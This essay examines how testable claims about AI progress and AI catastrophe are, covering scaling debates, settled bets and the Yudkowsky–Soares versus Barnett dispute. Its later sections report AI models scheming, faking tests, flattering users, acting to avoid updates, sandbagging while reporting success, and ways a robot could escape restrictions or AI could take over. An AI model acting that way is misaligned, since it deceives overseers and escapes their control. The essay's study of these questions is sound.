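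In his 2018 paper *Deep Learning*, Marcus wrote that the method "may well be approaching a wall", and added that he had anticipated this in 2012. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, published in 2024, he said he would "absolutely raise the same concerns" again. A criticism can stay true for twelve years while models improve in other respects, but if a wall is approaching, models should eventually reach it.

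In the 2022 essay Marcus recommended hybrids of neural networks and symbol manipulation, the rule-based processing that ordinary software does. In 2025 he wrote that new models which write and run computer code had vindicated this idea. That is a fair reading of the essay, but it makes his position hard to test. If a model fails, he can say it has hit the wall, and if it succeeds by running code, he can say he was right about symbols. He has since bet money on a list of named tasks with the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage.

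### What GPT-5000 would never learn

In January 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said on Lex Fridman's podcast that a machine trained on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves the objects on it, even if the machine was as powerful as a "GPT-5000". He thought that no text in the world explained this, because it is too obvious to write down.

LeCun gave an example and a mechanism, and he did not hedge. His claim was soon proved wrong. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, noted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that GPT-4 easily handled such questions a year later.

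A defender of the claim could say that GPT-4 may have read a transcript of the podcast, but a tester can deal with that by inventing new situations, such as a teapot on a sledge. They could also point out that GPT-4's training included images, in which case a tester could use a model trained only on text. Finally, they could say that the model produces the right words without understanding them. No answer to any question could refute that, so anyone who argues this should say what a model that did understand would do differently. Perhaps it would have to steer a robot arm around a kitchen, which is a much harder test, and one that LeCun did not mention.

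In 2023 LeCun gave a mathematical argument against language models that was easier to test. These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose each new token has the same probability *e* of taking the answer irreversibly off course. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*, which approaches zero as the answer gets longer. If *e* is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 attempts.

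OpenAI's o1 model showed the opposite in September 2024. It reasoned at length before answering, and the more it could write, the better it did on competition mathematics. LeCun's algebra is correct, but he had assumed that a model cannot recover from a mistake, and o1 often corrected its own. LeCun deserves credit for making an argument precise enough to be proved wrong in this way.

He still holds the general view that AI needs to learn from the physical world as infants do. At the end of 2025 he left Meta to start a company based on it. Starting the company doesn't make the view testable, but he will lose a good deal if he is wrong.

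### Five pictures and a judge

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, settled a claim of this kind with a bet. In June 2022 the best-known image generator, DALL-E 2, could not reliably place objects where a user asked. When asked for a red sphere on a blue cube, it might draw a blue sphere beside a red one. Alexander expected researchers to fix this soon. A reader called Vitor replied that the fault was fundamental because such systems had no internal model of the world, and that truly solving it might be as hard as building general AI.

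Alexander and his opponent bet $100 on whether an AI model could correctly draw five descriptions, one of which was a stained-glass woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder holding a key in its mouth. On 1 June 2025, the best available model would draw ten pictures for each description. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five, at least one picture was correct in every detail. If they disagreed about the result, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would decide.

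In September 2022 Alexander announced that he had won a three-year bet in three months, with pictures from Google's Imagen. Readers objected that the details were wrong. Edwin Chen, who runs the data-labelling company Surge AI, asked his staff to grade the pictures, and they concluded that Alexander had not won. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait. In July 2025 he again announced that he had won, with pictures from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and this time Gwern agreed.

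Alexander judged his own pictures poorly even though the terms of the bet were clear. Someone still had to decide whether a picture was "correct in every detail", including whether the raven had a key in its beak, and he wanted the key to be there. His mistake didn't decide the bet because the terms named a judge and fixed a date.

The terms were generous to him, though. A model that gets only one picture in fifteen right has about a 50% chance of producing at least one correct picture in ten, and so about the same chance of succeeding on at least three of five descriptions. Vitor could have asked for five correct pictures in ten. The result counts strongly against Vitor's view that the problem might be as hard as general AI, since hardly anyone thinks GPT-4o is a general AI. The bet never covered whether GPT-4o has an internal model of the world.

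### The slowdown of November 2024

The claim that scaling was reaching its limits became common again in late 2024. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, as saying that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. (Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which the model learns to predict text.) Bloomberg described similar trouble at Google and Anthropic. Within days Altman posted "there is no wall".

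Neither the reporters nor Altman named a measure of progress. The reporters relied largely on unnamed employees, who described a "smaller improvement" but gave no scale for it. Altman's "there is no wall" is consistent with any amount of progress above zero, and he did not say what would count as a wall.

Both sides could soon say that they had been right. Companies began to get large gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for good answers, and this produced "reasoning" models such as o1. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up at about that time on three of its four measures. The fourth, a set of coding tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no change. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the leading score on Epoch's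 index of general ability began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, just as newspapers were reporting a slowdown. The faster progress was at first limited to OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's followed about a year later.

### A measurable version of the scaling claim

OpenAI had the numbers that could have settled much of this argument, and it published them two years later. Pachocki (2026) reported the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* because he wants companies to base shared safety limits on that measure.

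Loss is easy to calculate, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens that actually come next in a text it has not seen. If the model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is 0.77. A lower loss means better prediction. Pachocki calls the same quantity log-perplexity.

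OpenAI measured 13 models on one fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%, although under the usual scaling laws progress should have slowed.

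Zvi Mowshowitz observes in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI's pretraining improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Nearly all the progress came from training done after pretraining. The reporters of 2024 were therefore broadly right about pretraining at OpenAI, and Altman was right that the models kept getting better.

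The steep stretch counts against anyone who thought the flat one was permanent, but people disagree about what caused it. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) attributes it mostly to catching up, and thinks OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of saved-up research at once. If so, the fast rate won't last. The measurement may also be misleading. OpenAI changed how it cuts text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort comparisons between older and newer models. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact; Mowshowitz doubts it, but grants that the sample of code is small. A developer can also lower its loss on code by putting more code into the training data, so general ability may not have improved as much. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan,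 2026) gives some reassurance, with a curve on which loss also falls over time at Anthropic.

Even a perfect loss curve would test only part of the scaling claim. OpenAI plotted loss against dates, but the claim is about computing power, so Raschka would like to see loss plotted against computing power. Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that freely downloadable models whose loss stays the same still gain on Epoch's index at 52% of the usual rate, with a margin from 35% to 75%, so models could improve a good deal while the loss curve stayed flat. Conversely, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad indices of ability show no jump to match the one in OpenAI's loss. Researchers at METR suggest this is because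 models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

The figures don't directly test the claim that AI will never do certain things, because nobody knows in advance which abilities appear at which level of loss. They have no bearing on the claim that change will be slow, because a model can get better at predicting code without hospitals changing how they work.

A sceptic could now state the scaling claim in a form that can be checked: *There is a 70% chance that OpenAI's best pretrained model at the end of 2027 will have a loss no more than 0.03 below that of its best model at the end of 2026, measured on the same code and with the same tokens. METR will check the figures.* The sceptic would be right if loss fell at the old rate, but wrong by a wide margin if it fell at the new one.

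### When will slow change have been too fast?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they consider it comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect its effects to be large but spread over decades, so critics have little to check in any one year.

But they have offered some earlier tests. According to a commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan has said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. Those two years are nearly over, and AI agents now do so many kinds of computer work that whether the test has been met depends on how one reads "fairly general-purpose" and "out of the box".

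In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with members of the AI 2027 team. The two groups agreed that existing benchmarks would probably reach their ceilings by 2028, and that AI would still be failing at routine real-world tasks until at least 2029. The first forecast is easy to check, but the second can't be checked without a failure rate, because an assistant that booked the wrong train once in a million journeys would still be failing. The statement treats AI as a normal technology only until "strong AGI" arrives. That condition is reasonable if people can recognise strong AGI by its abilities. But if they recognise it by the upheaval it causes, the claim that AI is a normal technology becomes true by definition, because any AI that changed society quickly would count as strong AGI.

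The latest version of the claim that AI has reached its limits is partly about ability. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. A proof or a working program is easy to verify, but the value of a research paper is a matter of judgement. Their main evidence is a trial in which AI agents wrote research papers and expert reviewers firmly rejected them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, by Owen (2026) of Epoch AI, also presents early evidence that it can't.

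These results show that a gap exists, but showing that it is growing requires measuring both sides at least twice. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their open-ended trials regularly, which would cover only one side.

They would also have to choose a measure of the gap, because reasonable measures can give opposite results. Suppose AI succeeds at 80% of verifiable tasks and 10% of open-ended ones this year, and at 98% and 40% next year. The gap shrinks from 70 percentage points to 58, but the ratio between the odds of success grows from 36 (4 to 1 compared with 1 to 9) to about 74 (49 to 1 compared with 2 to 3). Someone who picked the measure after seeing the results could claim either that the gap had shrunk or that it had grown.

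Differences in difficulty also complicate the comparison between verifiable and open-ended tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its agents fail at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference software, which runs finished models. Engineers can test such code for speed and correctness, so AI does badly on some verifiable tasks. A fair comparison would need verifiable and open-ended tasks that take skilled people equally long.

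The categories could also shift. Once AI does some kind of open-ended work reliably, somebody will probably have found a good way to grade it, and a defender of the claim can then say it was verifiable all along. To prevent this, Kapoor and colleagues could choose 100 research tasks that each take a skilled person about a week, and ask a panel that includes their critics to label each one "verifiable" or "open-ended" before any AI attempts it. Once a year, reviewers would grade the work of people and AI without knowing which was which, with the odds ratio as the agreed measure. If the ratio fell two years running, the chasm would not be growing, even if AI was still much worse at open-ended work.

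## Are predictions of AI catastrophe unfalsifiable?

People who predict that AI will wipe out humanity are talking about a machine that does not exist yet, unlike sceptics of AI's abilities, who argue about machines anyone can try. Critics of the prediction complain that nothing existing machines do could ever count against it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known prediction of this kind in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its central claim is that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds an artificial superintelligence using anything remotely like current techniques (*IABIED Book Review*). A superintelligence is an AI that far outperforms people at almost all mental work.

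Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone is falsifiable if read literally, because one such system that left people alive would refute it. But if a company announced a superintelligence in 2030 and everyone was still alive in 2035, a defender could say that the machine was not really superintelligent, that its makers had used very different techniques, or that the deaths were still to come. Yudkowsky and Soares could prevent this by saying now which abilities would count as superintelligence and how soon after it was built people would die.

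About a third of the book is a story in which an AI called Sable kills everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, that the story "isn't a prediction", so showing that its details are wrong doesn't refute them.

### The charge

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu founded the start-up Mechanize to automate human work. They wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) in reply to critics who tell them that this work will destroy the world. They ask what Yudkowsky and Soares's theory implies about the AI that companies have already trained. They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask Yudkowsky and Soares to produce a murderous superintelligence. But if the theory makes testable predictions only about future superintelligences, they write, then it is "functionally unfalsifiable".

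The theory is about training. Developers train a modern AI by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers inside a network to make its output slightly better, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes and produced people who love ice cream and use contraception. They expect a helpful AI to have drives that make it helpful in ordinary conditions, but that lead it to act differently once it is powerful enough to have other options.

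Barnett and colleagues think the comparison with evolution fails. Evolution can change only the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts every connection in the network directly, so they consider it closer to human learning. For example, someone who grows up in a society that abhors lending money at interest will very probably abhor it too. This is an ordinary disagreement about how training works, and neither side is being evasive.

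The charge of unfalsifiability is about how Yudkowsky and Soares treat evidence. Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use AI every day, in situations that never came up in its training, and "rarely, if ever" catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer, in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, that an AI's friendly talk is weak evidence because its developers trained it to talk that way. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could raise the same doubt about a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. The coworker might be generous or planning to poison everyone, but without specific evidence of a plot nobody takes the second idea seriously.

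The cookie comparison is only partly right. Suppose a friendly AI would sound friendly 99% of the time, and a hostile one that had learned to sound friendly would do so 98% of the time. One friendly remark then has a likelihood ratio of 99/98, or about 1.01, which is very weak evidence. We trust colleagues mainly because we have long experience of what colleagues want, and because nobody has spent months training the malicious ones to seem generous. But small ratios multiply, so a hundred independent observations like that one would favour the friendly AI by nearly 3 to 1, and five hundred by about 160 to 1. Good behaviour across many unfamiliar situations is therefore some evidence that an AI is friendly, although a million similar chats with one model are far from a million independent tests.

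Barnett and colleagues also object to the theory's history. Yudkowsky and Soares were writing about the dangers of AI well before large language models appeared. Barnett and colleagues say the two didn't anticipate these models or how easily developers would get such capable AI to behave in a friendly way, but have since maintained that their theory was compatible with both all along. Barnett and colleagues don't decide whether the theory was always vague or whether its defenders reinterpreted it later, as Popper accused Marx's followers of doing.

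Two of the complaints are hard to reconcile. Barnett and colleagues say that the theory can accommodate any observation, but also that it would "most naturally predict" murderous plots that nobody has seen. If the absence of plots counts against the theory, then it is falsifiable and has begun to fail. They could reply that defenders withdraw that prediction whenever it fails, but then they would need to show where somebody made it. S.K., a commenter who answered the essay paragraph by paragraph on the forum LessWrong, denies that the theory implies plots by present models, because no existing model could survive without people or take over the world, so one that tried would gain nothing. That is reasonable, but it postpones the test until there is a model that could succeed.

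The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had made a cruder version of the charge in a June 2023 essay. He asked what the testable hypothesis was, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know we were entering a danger zone. He called the fear of AI a conspiracy theory and questioned the motives of people who voice it. Fortune (2023) noted that AI is core to many of the start-ups he invests in, so his own motives can be questioned too.

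Andreessen's claims would also fail his test. Fortune quotes him as saying that AI has no goals and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. It is hard to think of any behaviour that would refute this, since he can describe whatever an AI does as a technical response to a prompt. But his question about the danger zone is good, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't answer it. They argue that engineers can test their ideas only before AI becomes able to kill everyone, and that after that the ideas must work the first time. In a passage that appears in Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, they add that nobody knows where the line between before and after is.

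### Can the end be easier to foresee than the middle?

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish "hard calls", such as which numbers will win next week's lottery, from "easy calls", such as that your ticket will lose. Similarly, an ice cube dropped into hot water will melt, even though nobody can calculate where each of its molecules will be ten minutes later. A beginner can be sure of losing to the chess program Stockfish without being able to predict its moves. Yudkowsky and Soares consider human extinction by superintelligence an easy call too.

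We are confident about each of these cases because we have a record of others like it. Lotteries publish their odds, people have watched many ice cubes melt, and Stockfish has beaten almost everyone. We have no such record for superintelligence. The chess example also assumes that the AI would try to defeat us, which is part of the dispute, because chess players by definition want to beat each other. Quirk, who found much of the book persuasive, agrees that artificial minds will greatly exceed ours and could defeat us, but is less sure that they would decide to. Easy calls can also fail, as the book acknowledges. In 1972 anyone would have predicted that Vesna Vulović, a flight attendant, would die when her plane broke up in mid-air, but she survived.

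Critics answer that someone who can predict an outcome can usually predict some of what will happen before it. An astronomer who calculates that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 2040 can also say where it will appear in the sky next week, and if it isn't there, the calculation is wrong. Climate scientists can't forecast the weather on a given day in 2100, but their projections for that year include temperatures for 2040 and 2070, which anyone will be able to check against measurements.

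Defenders of the book have better examples than the lottery. Chemists can often predict the final products of a reaction, even when its intermediate stages are too brief to observe. Nobody can predict when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it is still intact after an hour is one in 2⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion.

Physicists can't predict when a single radioactive atom will decay, but they can predict precisely how much of a large sample will have decayed at any given time. If the half-life is one minute, half the sample will have decayed after one minute and three-quarters after two. Similarly, it would be unfair to demand that Yudkowsky and Soares predict what one chatbot will do on one afternoon. But their theory concerns a method that companies have used to train hundreds of models, so it should imply something about how often such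 models show unwanted drives, and whether that happens more or less often as they become more capable.

How much a critic may demand also depends on how strong the claim is. Leonardo da Vinci could infer from birds, without knowing anything about engines, that flight was physically possible. The human brain shows that intelligence is physically possible, and we don't need a detailed theory to suspect that something much more intelligent than us could be dangerous. Someone who claims only this needn't make predictions about next year. But Yudkowsky and Soares claim that death is almost certain. That requires a theory that rules out nearly every other outcome, and such an informative theory would normally rule out some nearer-term outcomes too.

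### Is "it will go fine" any easier to test?

Defenders of the book also say that critics apply the test to only one side. Whether a prediction is testable depends on which rival prediction it is compared with. If two forecasters expect the same events until a superintelligence arrives, no earlier event can favour either forecast, so "it will kill us" and "it will go fine" both remain untested until then.

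Defenders of the theory add that people who feared AI catastrophe did make testable predictions, but in disputes with different opponents. These people predicted that AI would become general, when many experts expected separate narrow tools, and that it would act on its own rather than only answer questions. Both predictions look good now that AI agents finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day. Some defenders are irritated by people who used to say that advanced AI was not coming, and who now accept that it is but call the rest of the theory unfalsifiable.

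These successes are strong evidence against anyone who expected AI to stay narrow, but they are almost no help in deciding between Yudkowsky and Soares's view and that of Barnett and colleagues, who started a company to automate work and also expect AI to do people's jobs. Correctly predicting that AI would become powerful is weak evidence about what it will do with that power. Ray Kurzweil, for example, predicted human-level AI long ago and is optimistic about it.

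Critics have a serious objection to the idea that both sides are equally untestable. Someone who predicts that Jesus will return can always say it hasn't happened yet, but someone who predicts that he won't could be proved wrong tomorrow. The same difference exists between "AI will one day kill everyone" and "AI will never kill everyone."

Defenders reply that a believer who gives the return a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening on any given day loses about 0.00014 bits to the doubter with each uneventful day, or roughly half a bit in ten years. This is correct, but it doesn't help test Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis, which is about what happens after somebody builds a superintelligence. Until then both sides expect us to survive, so neither gains anything when we do.

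The two claims therefore differ in logic, but a critic cannot treat the lack of a decisive test as evidence of safety. Without one, each side has to rely on what it already thought probable. Barnett and colleagues reason from cars, planes and electricity, which engineers made safer by building them, watching them fail and improving them, while Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would not give its makers a second attempt.

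Specific reassurances are also hard to test. According to *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), Yann LeCun expects people's AI assistants to protect them from manipulative AI much as a spam filter protects an inbox. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence forever, compares the attempt to building a perpetual motion machine. Neither man has been able to test his view on a superintelligence.

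Koçak and colleagues used several language models to break down arguments made by guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. They found 209 conclusions about whether AI threatens humanity's existence, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Opponents rarely disagreed about current facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, agree about the present state of the technology and both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. The podcast's guests are not a random sample of experts, but the finding helps explain why news about today's models rarely changes anyone's mind.

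An untested warning can still be a good reason to act. S.K. says even a 20% chance of genocide would make building a superintelligence a bad idea, and Quirk would oppose it whether the chance was 10%, 50% or 90%. A person who argues this way needs much less evidence than someone who claims near certainty, but still needs some reason to think the chance isn't as low as one in a billion.

### Why a simple model may miss the danger

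If a live test is out of the question, mathematics or a simulation may not settle the matter either. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) explains why, without taking a position on whether AI will cause human extinction.

In one example, Alice has pointed a rocket straight at the Moon and is sure it will land there. Bob says it will miss, because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. They agree to settle the argument with a model. A model in which the Moon stands still will show a perfect landing, but it can't settle the argument, because it leaves out the motion that Bob's objection depends on. A useful model can be inaccurate in many other ways, but it has to include that motion.

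One argument for AI catastrophe is an extreme form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In this form, an AI's pursuit of virtually any goal to the extreme will end in human extinction. Each of the argument's four steps sets a requirement that a model must meet.

| Step in the argument | What a model must include | A world that fails |
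|---|---|---|
| People cannot state exactly what they value | Human welfare that depends on details of the world and is not a built-in quantity | One where the AI has two buttons, "help" and "harm" |
| Almost anything is useful as a resource, so an AI with a slightly wrong goal has reason to take things apart | Objects that the AI can change or dismantle | An online conference venue with fixed furniture |
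| Enough disruption kills everyone, since people depend on their surroundings | Outcomes that stand for human extinction | A boat-racing game where the worst outcome is a crash |
| A sufficiently powerful AI gets round any restriction | At least one way round, such as people it can persuade, copies of itself, barriers it can break or surprises for its designers | A model of the Earth inside the game Minecraft |

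To illustrate the last step, Kovarik and colleagues imagine a robot whose makers draw a chalk circle round it and tell it to stay inside. The robot could talk someone into working for it, build a second robot that hasn't been given the order, damage its own cameras so that it can't see the chalk, or rub the chalk out. In a model that treated the circle as a law of nature, a mathematician could prove that the robot was safe, but the proof wouldn't show that a real robot was safe.

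Each requirement makes the model more complicated. A model that meets all of them is probably too complicated for even an outstanding team to find the AI's best strategy and prove that it is the best, so any model simple enough to solve probably leaves out something the argument needs. The real world meets every requirement, but experimenting in it may mean building more and more powerful AI, which might itself be dangerous. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the danger if it is real.

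They present their conclusion only as a possibility. They show that certain models are uninformative, but they only suspect that every informative model will be too hard to solve. They also point out that their version of the law assumes unlimited optimising power, which no real AI may ever have, and that researchers might learn a good deal by studying parts of the problem separately.

The argument supports neither side, because a toy world where the AI behaves well is as uninformative as one where it kills everyone. If believers in catastrophe answer every failed test by saying that the danger exists but science can't detect it, their answer fits a world without danger equally well.

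### Misbehaving models as evidence

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence from existing models. The book's website lists six cases:

- An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 schemed, left itself secret notes and tried to write self-spreading malware.
- In a scenario that Anthropic invented, nine out of ten models showed, or at least acted out, a willingness to kill a person to avoid an update.
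- Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on programming tasks by faking tests.
- xAI's Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares say these six cases look just like what their theory of "alien drives" predicts, and nothing like what one would expect if making AIs nice were easy. Barnett and colleagues reply that all six are distinctly human, pointing out, for example, that Hitler was a real person. They take the list as evidence that AIs have human drives, and add that such behaviour is rare.

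Neither side said beforehand what would count as human or alien. Language models learn from human writing, so almost anything they do will resemble something a person has done or imagined, and the "human drives" theory can accommodate it. Yudkowsky and Soares list other behaviour that is harder to call human. Two chatbots left talking to each other drift into strange gibberish, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walled Minecraft players into a small box to "protect" them. S.K. adds GPT-4o's obsession with spirals. Barnett and colleagues do not discuss these examples.

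The distinction between human and alien drives may matter less than both sides suppose. S.K. points out that human drives can be dangerous, citing the many Germans who endorsed Nazism. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay thinks that a superintelligent human would also carry a high risk of disaster. Alien drives may be tolerable. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that developers should aim for AI that follows instructions safely, because this leaves more room for error than AI that pursues long-term goals of its own as hard as it can.

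New cases probably wouldn't settle the argument, because each camp could fit them into its own view. Suppose testers tell a model to break into a practice copy of a company's website, and it breaks into the real one. When they question it later, it says that attacking real companies is wrong.

Yudkowsky and Soares had written that an AI that knows what friendly behaviour is won't necessarily act that way, and the incident fits this closely. Barnett and colleagues had called reward hacking, where an AI finds an illegitimate way to succeed at its task, a plausible future risk because existing models already did it. A model that attacks a bystander during an exercise arguably fits that description too. Barnett and colleagues had also said that developers make AI safer by fixing problems from one version to the next, and newer Claude models did attack less. But their output also stated more often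 that they were being tested, so they may have improved partly because they recognised the test.

A model might also disapprove of a project, quietly do it badly and report that all went well. Its developers would not have intended this, and the model would have hidden it from them, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. But human employees sometimes do the same, so Barnett and colleagues could attribute it to human drives.

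Cases like these can't favour either camp unless both give probabilities in advance. Suppose the alien-drives theory gave a 90% chance that a new model would misbehave on a certain test, and its rival gave 60%. If the model misbehaved, someone who had thought the two theories equally likely should raise their probability for alien drives from 50% to 60%. If it behaved well, they should lower it to 20%. Before the test, they should expect misbehaviour with a probability of 75%, so the weighted average of the two possible results is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%, which is where they started. Anyone who counts misbehaviour as evidence for the theory must therefore count good behaviour as evidence against it, and in this example good behaviour would change their view more.

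Yudkowsky and Soares find this difficult. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* they respond to a finding that seems to favour optimists by saying that a language model switches easily between personas, and that what matters is the machinery that chooses the persona. They also warn that lessons from today's models may not carry over to a superintelligence. If so, the six cases are much weaker evidence too. Barnett and colleagues have the reverse problem. They count ordinary good behaviour as evidence for their view but dismiss bad behaviour as rare, without saying how rare it would have to be. If people had 100 million conversations with AI a day and it schemed in one in a million of them, there would be 100 cases a day.

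We can infer from each side's own words what evidence should change its views. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the revealing moments come in strange, high-pressure situations, and that no company has managed to prevent jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. They should become somewhat less confident if a model resisted the best jailbreakers for a year and behaved well under pressure when it did not suspect it was being tested. Barnett and colleagues ask for specific evidence of hostile intent. They should become more worried if investigators found a model in ordinary use hiding a plan from its developers and pursuing it over many separate conversations.

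Sceptics would also have to say which experiments they will accept. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum complains that when researchers demonstrate a dangerous behaviour, people dismiss the setting as a toy, although the researchers only meant to show that the behaviour was plausible. A sceptic who rejects every artificial setting will get no evidence until an AI behaves that way outside an experiment.

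### What each side can test before the event

Some claims in this dispute are about present-day training, and others are about a future AI that may leave nobody able to record the result or collect on a bet.

| Claim | Who relies on it | Can anyone test it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Training leaves AI with drives that nobody intended | Yudkowsky and Soares | Yes. Testers can count unexplained misbehaviour in each new model, provided both sides first say what rate they expect. |
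| Developers remove such faults by fixing one version after another | Barnett and colleagues | Yes. Misbehaviour should become rarer on tests that the developers have never seen and that the model doesn't recognise as tests. |
| Weaker AI is a good guide to how a superintelligence will behave | Barnett and colleagues | Partly. Researchers can check how well each model's behaviour predicts that of the next, but not the final step. |
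| A superintelligence could defeat humanity | Yudkowsky and Soares | In pieces, such as how well AI can hack or persuade. |
| A superintelligence would choose to do so | Yudkowsky and Soares | No. |

The third row offers the best chance of progress. Before a company released a new model, both camps could study the current one and forecast how often the new one would misbehave on a secret set of high-pressure tests. If forecasts based on weaker models proved accurate through several large jumps in ability, the claim that lessons from weaker models don't carry over to stronger ones would look much weaker. If the new models kept surprising both camps, Barnett and colleagues would have less reason to rely on the good behavior of today's chatbots.

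Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AI can sometimes resist control but can't take over the world. They compare such AI to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but can't conquer anyone. They think people would have time to notice and correct problems. Yudkowsky and Soares reply with a story about people who try to enslave dragons. Whether the dragons grow up quickly or slowly makes little difference, because once mature they will coordinate to kill their masters. A peaceful middle period would therefore fit both views, unless researchers could look inside the models and tell whether they were waiting for a chance to take over.

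## What does it take to turn a dispute about AI into a bet that can be settled?

To bet on a disagreement, people have to agree on an event, a date, a measure and a judge, because neither side will risk anything on wording that the other can reinterpret. Scott Alexander and Vitor managed this fairly easily, since they disagreed about what an image generator could draw. Agreeing on terms is much harder when the dispute is about how soon, or how suddenly, AI will transform the world.

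### A mathematics medal stands in for the course of history

In late 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued about whether very powerful AI will arrive suddenly. Christiano expected gradual change, and he expressed this as a prediction about world economic output, which now takes about 25 years to double. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted that output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Yudkowsky compared advanced AI to the atomic bomb, which had no slightly worse forerunner to serve as a warning. People will have time to test AI a little less capable than themselves if Christiano is right, but will need safety methods ready beforehand if Yudkowsky is. Christiano himself gave a sudden change about a one-in-three chance, so their views were closer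 than this contrast suggests.

Christiano's prediction about world output could not be checked until the upheaval had begun, so he and Yudkowsky looked for a disagreement they could settle sooner. They first argued over EfficientZero, a program that had learned to play Atari games from very little practice. Yudkowsky suggested that, if the reports were true, the program falsified Christiano's view as applied to current AI. Then Gwern estimated that the previous method would have needed only about four times as much practice to do as well. Christiano guessed that methods had improved fourfold and then twofold in the two years before, so another fourfold gain was not surprising. Yudkowsky agreed and granted him "a Bayes point", meaning a small gain in credibility.

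Christiano concluded from this that if surprising news counts against someone who expects gradual progress, all unsurprising news has to count in their favour. Yudkowsky agreed but pointed out that most weeks are uneventful even when progress is jerky. Christiano would therefore gain a little almost every week, and Yudkowsky would gain a larger amount every year or two.

Yudkowsky also listed events that he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, but the two men turned out not to disagree about two of them. Christiano did not expect ordinary programmers ever to earn $10 million a year, or anyone to spend $10 trillion on training a model until after people had faced the danger from AI. Christiano was willing to bet that the world economy would double within a four-year period before the world ended, but Yudkowsky could win that bet only when the end was already close.

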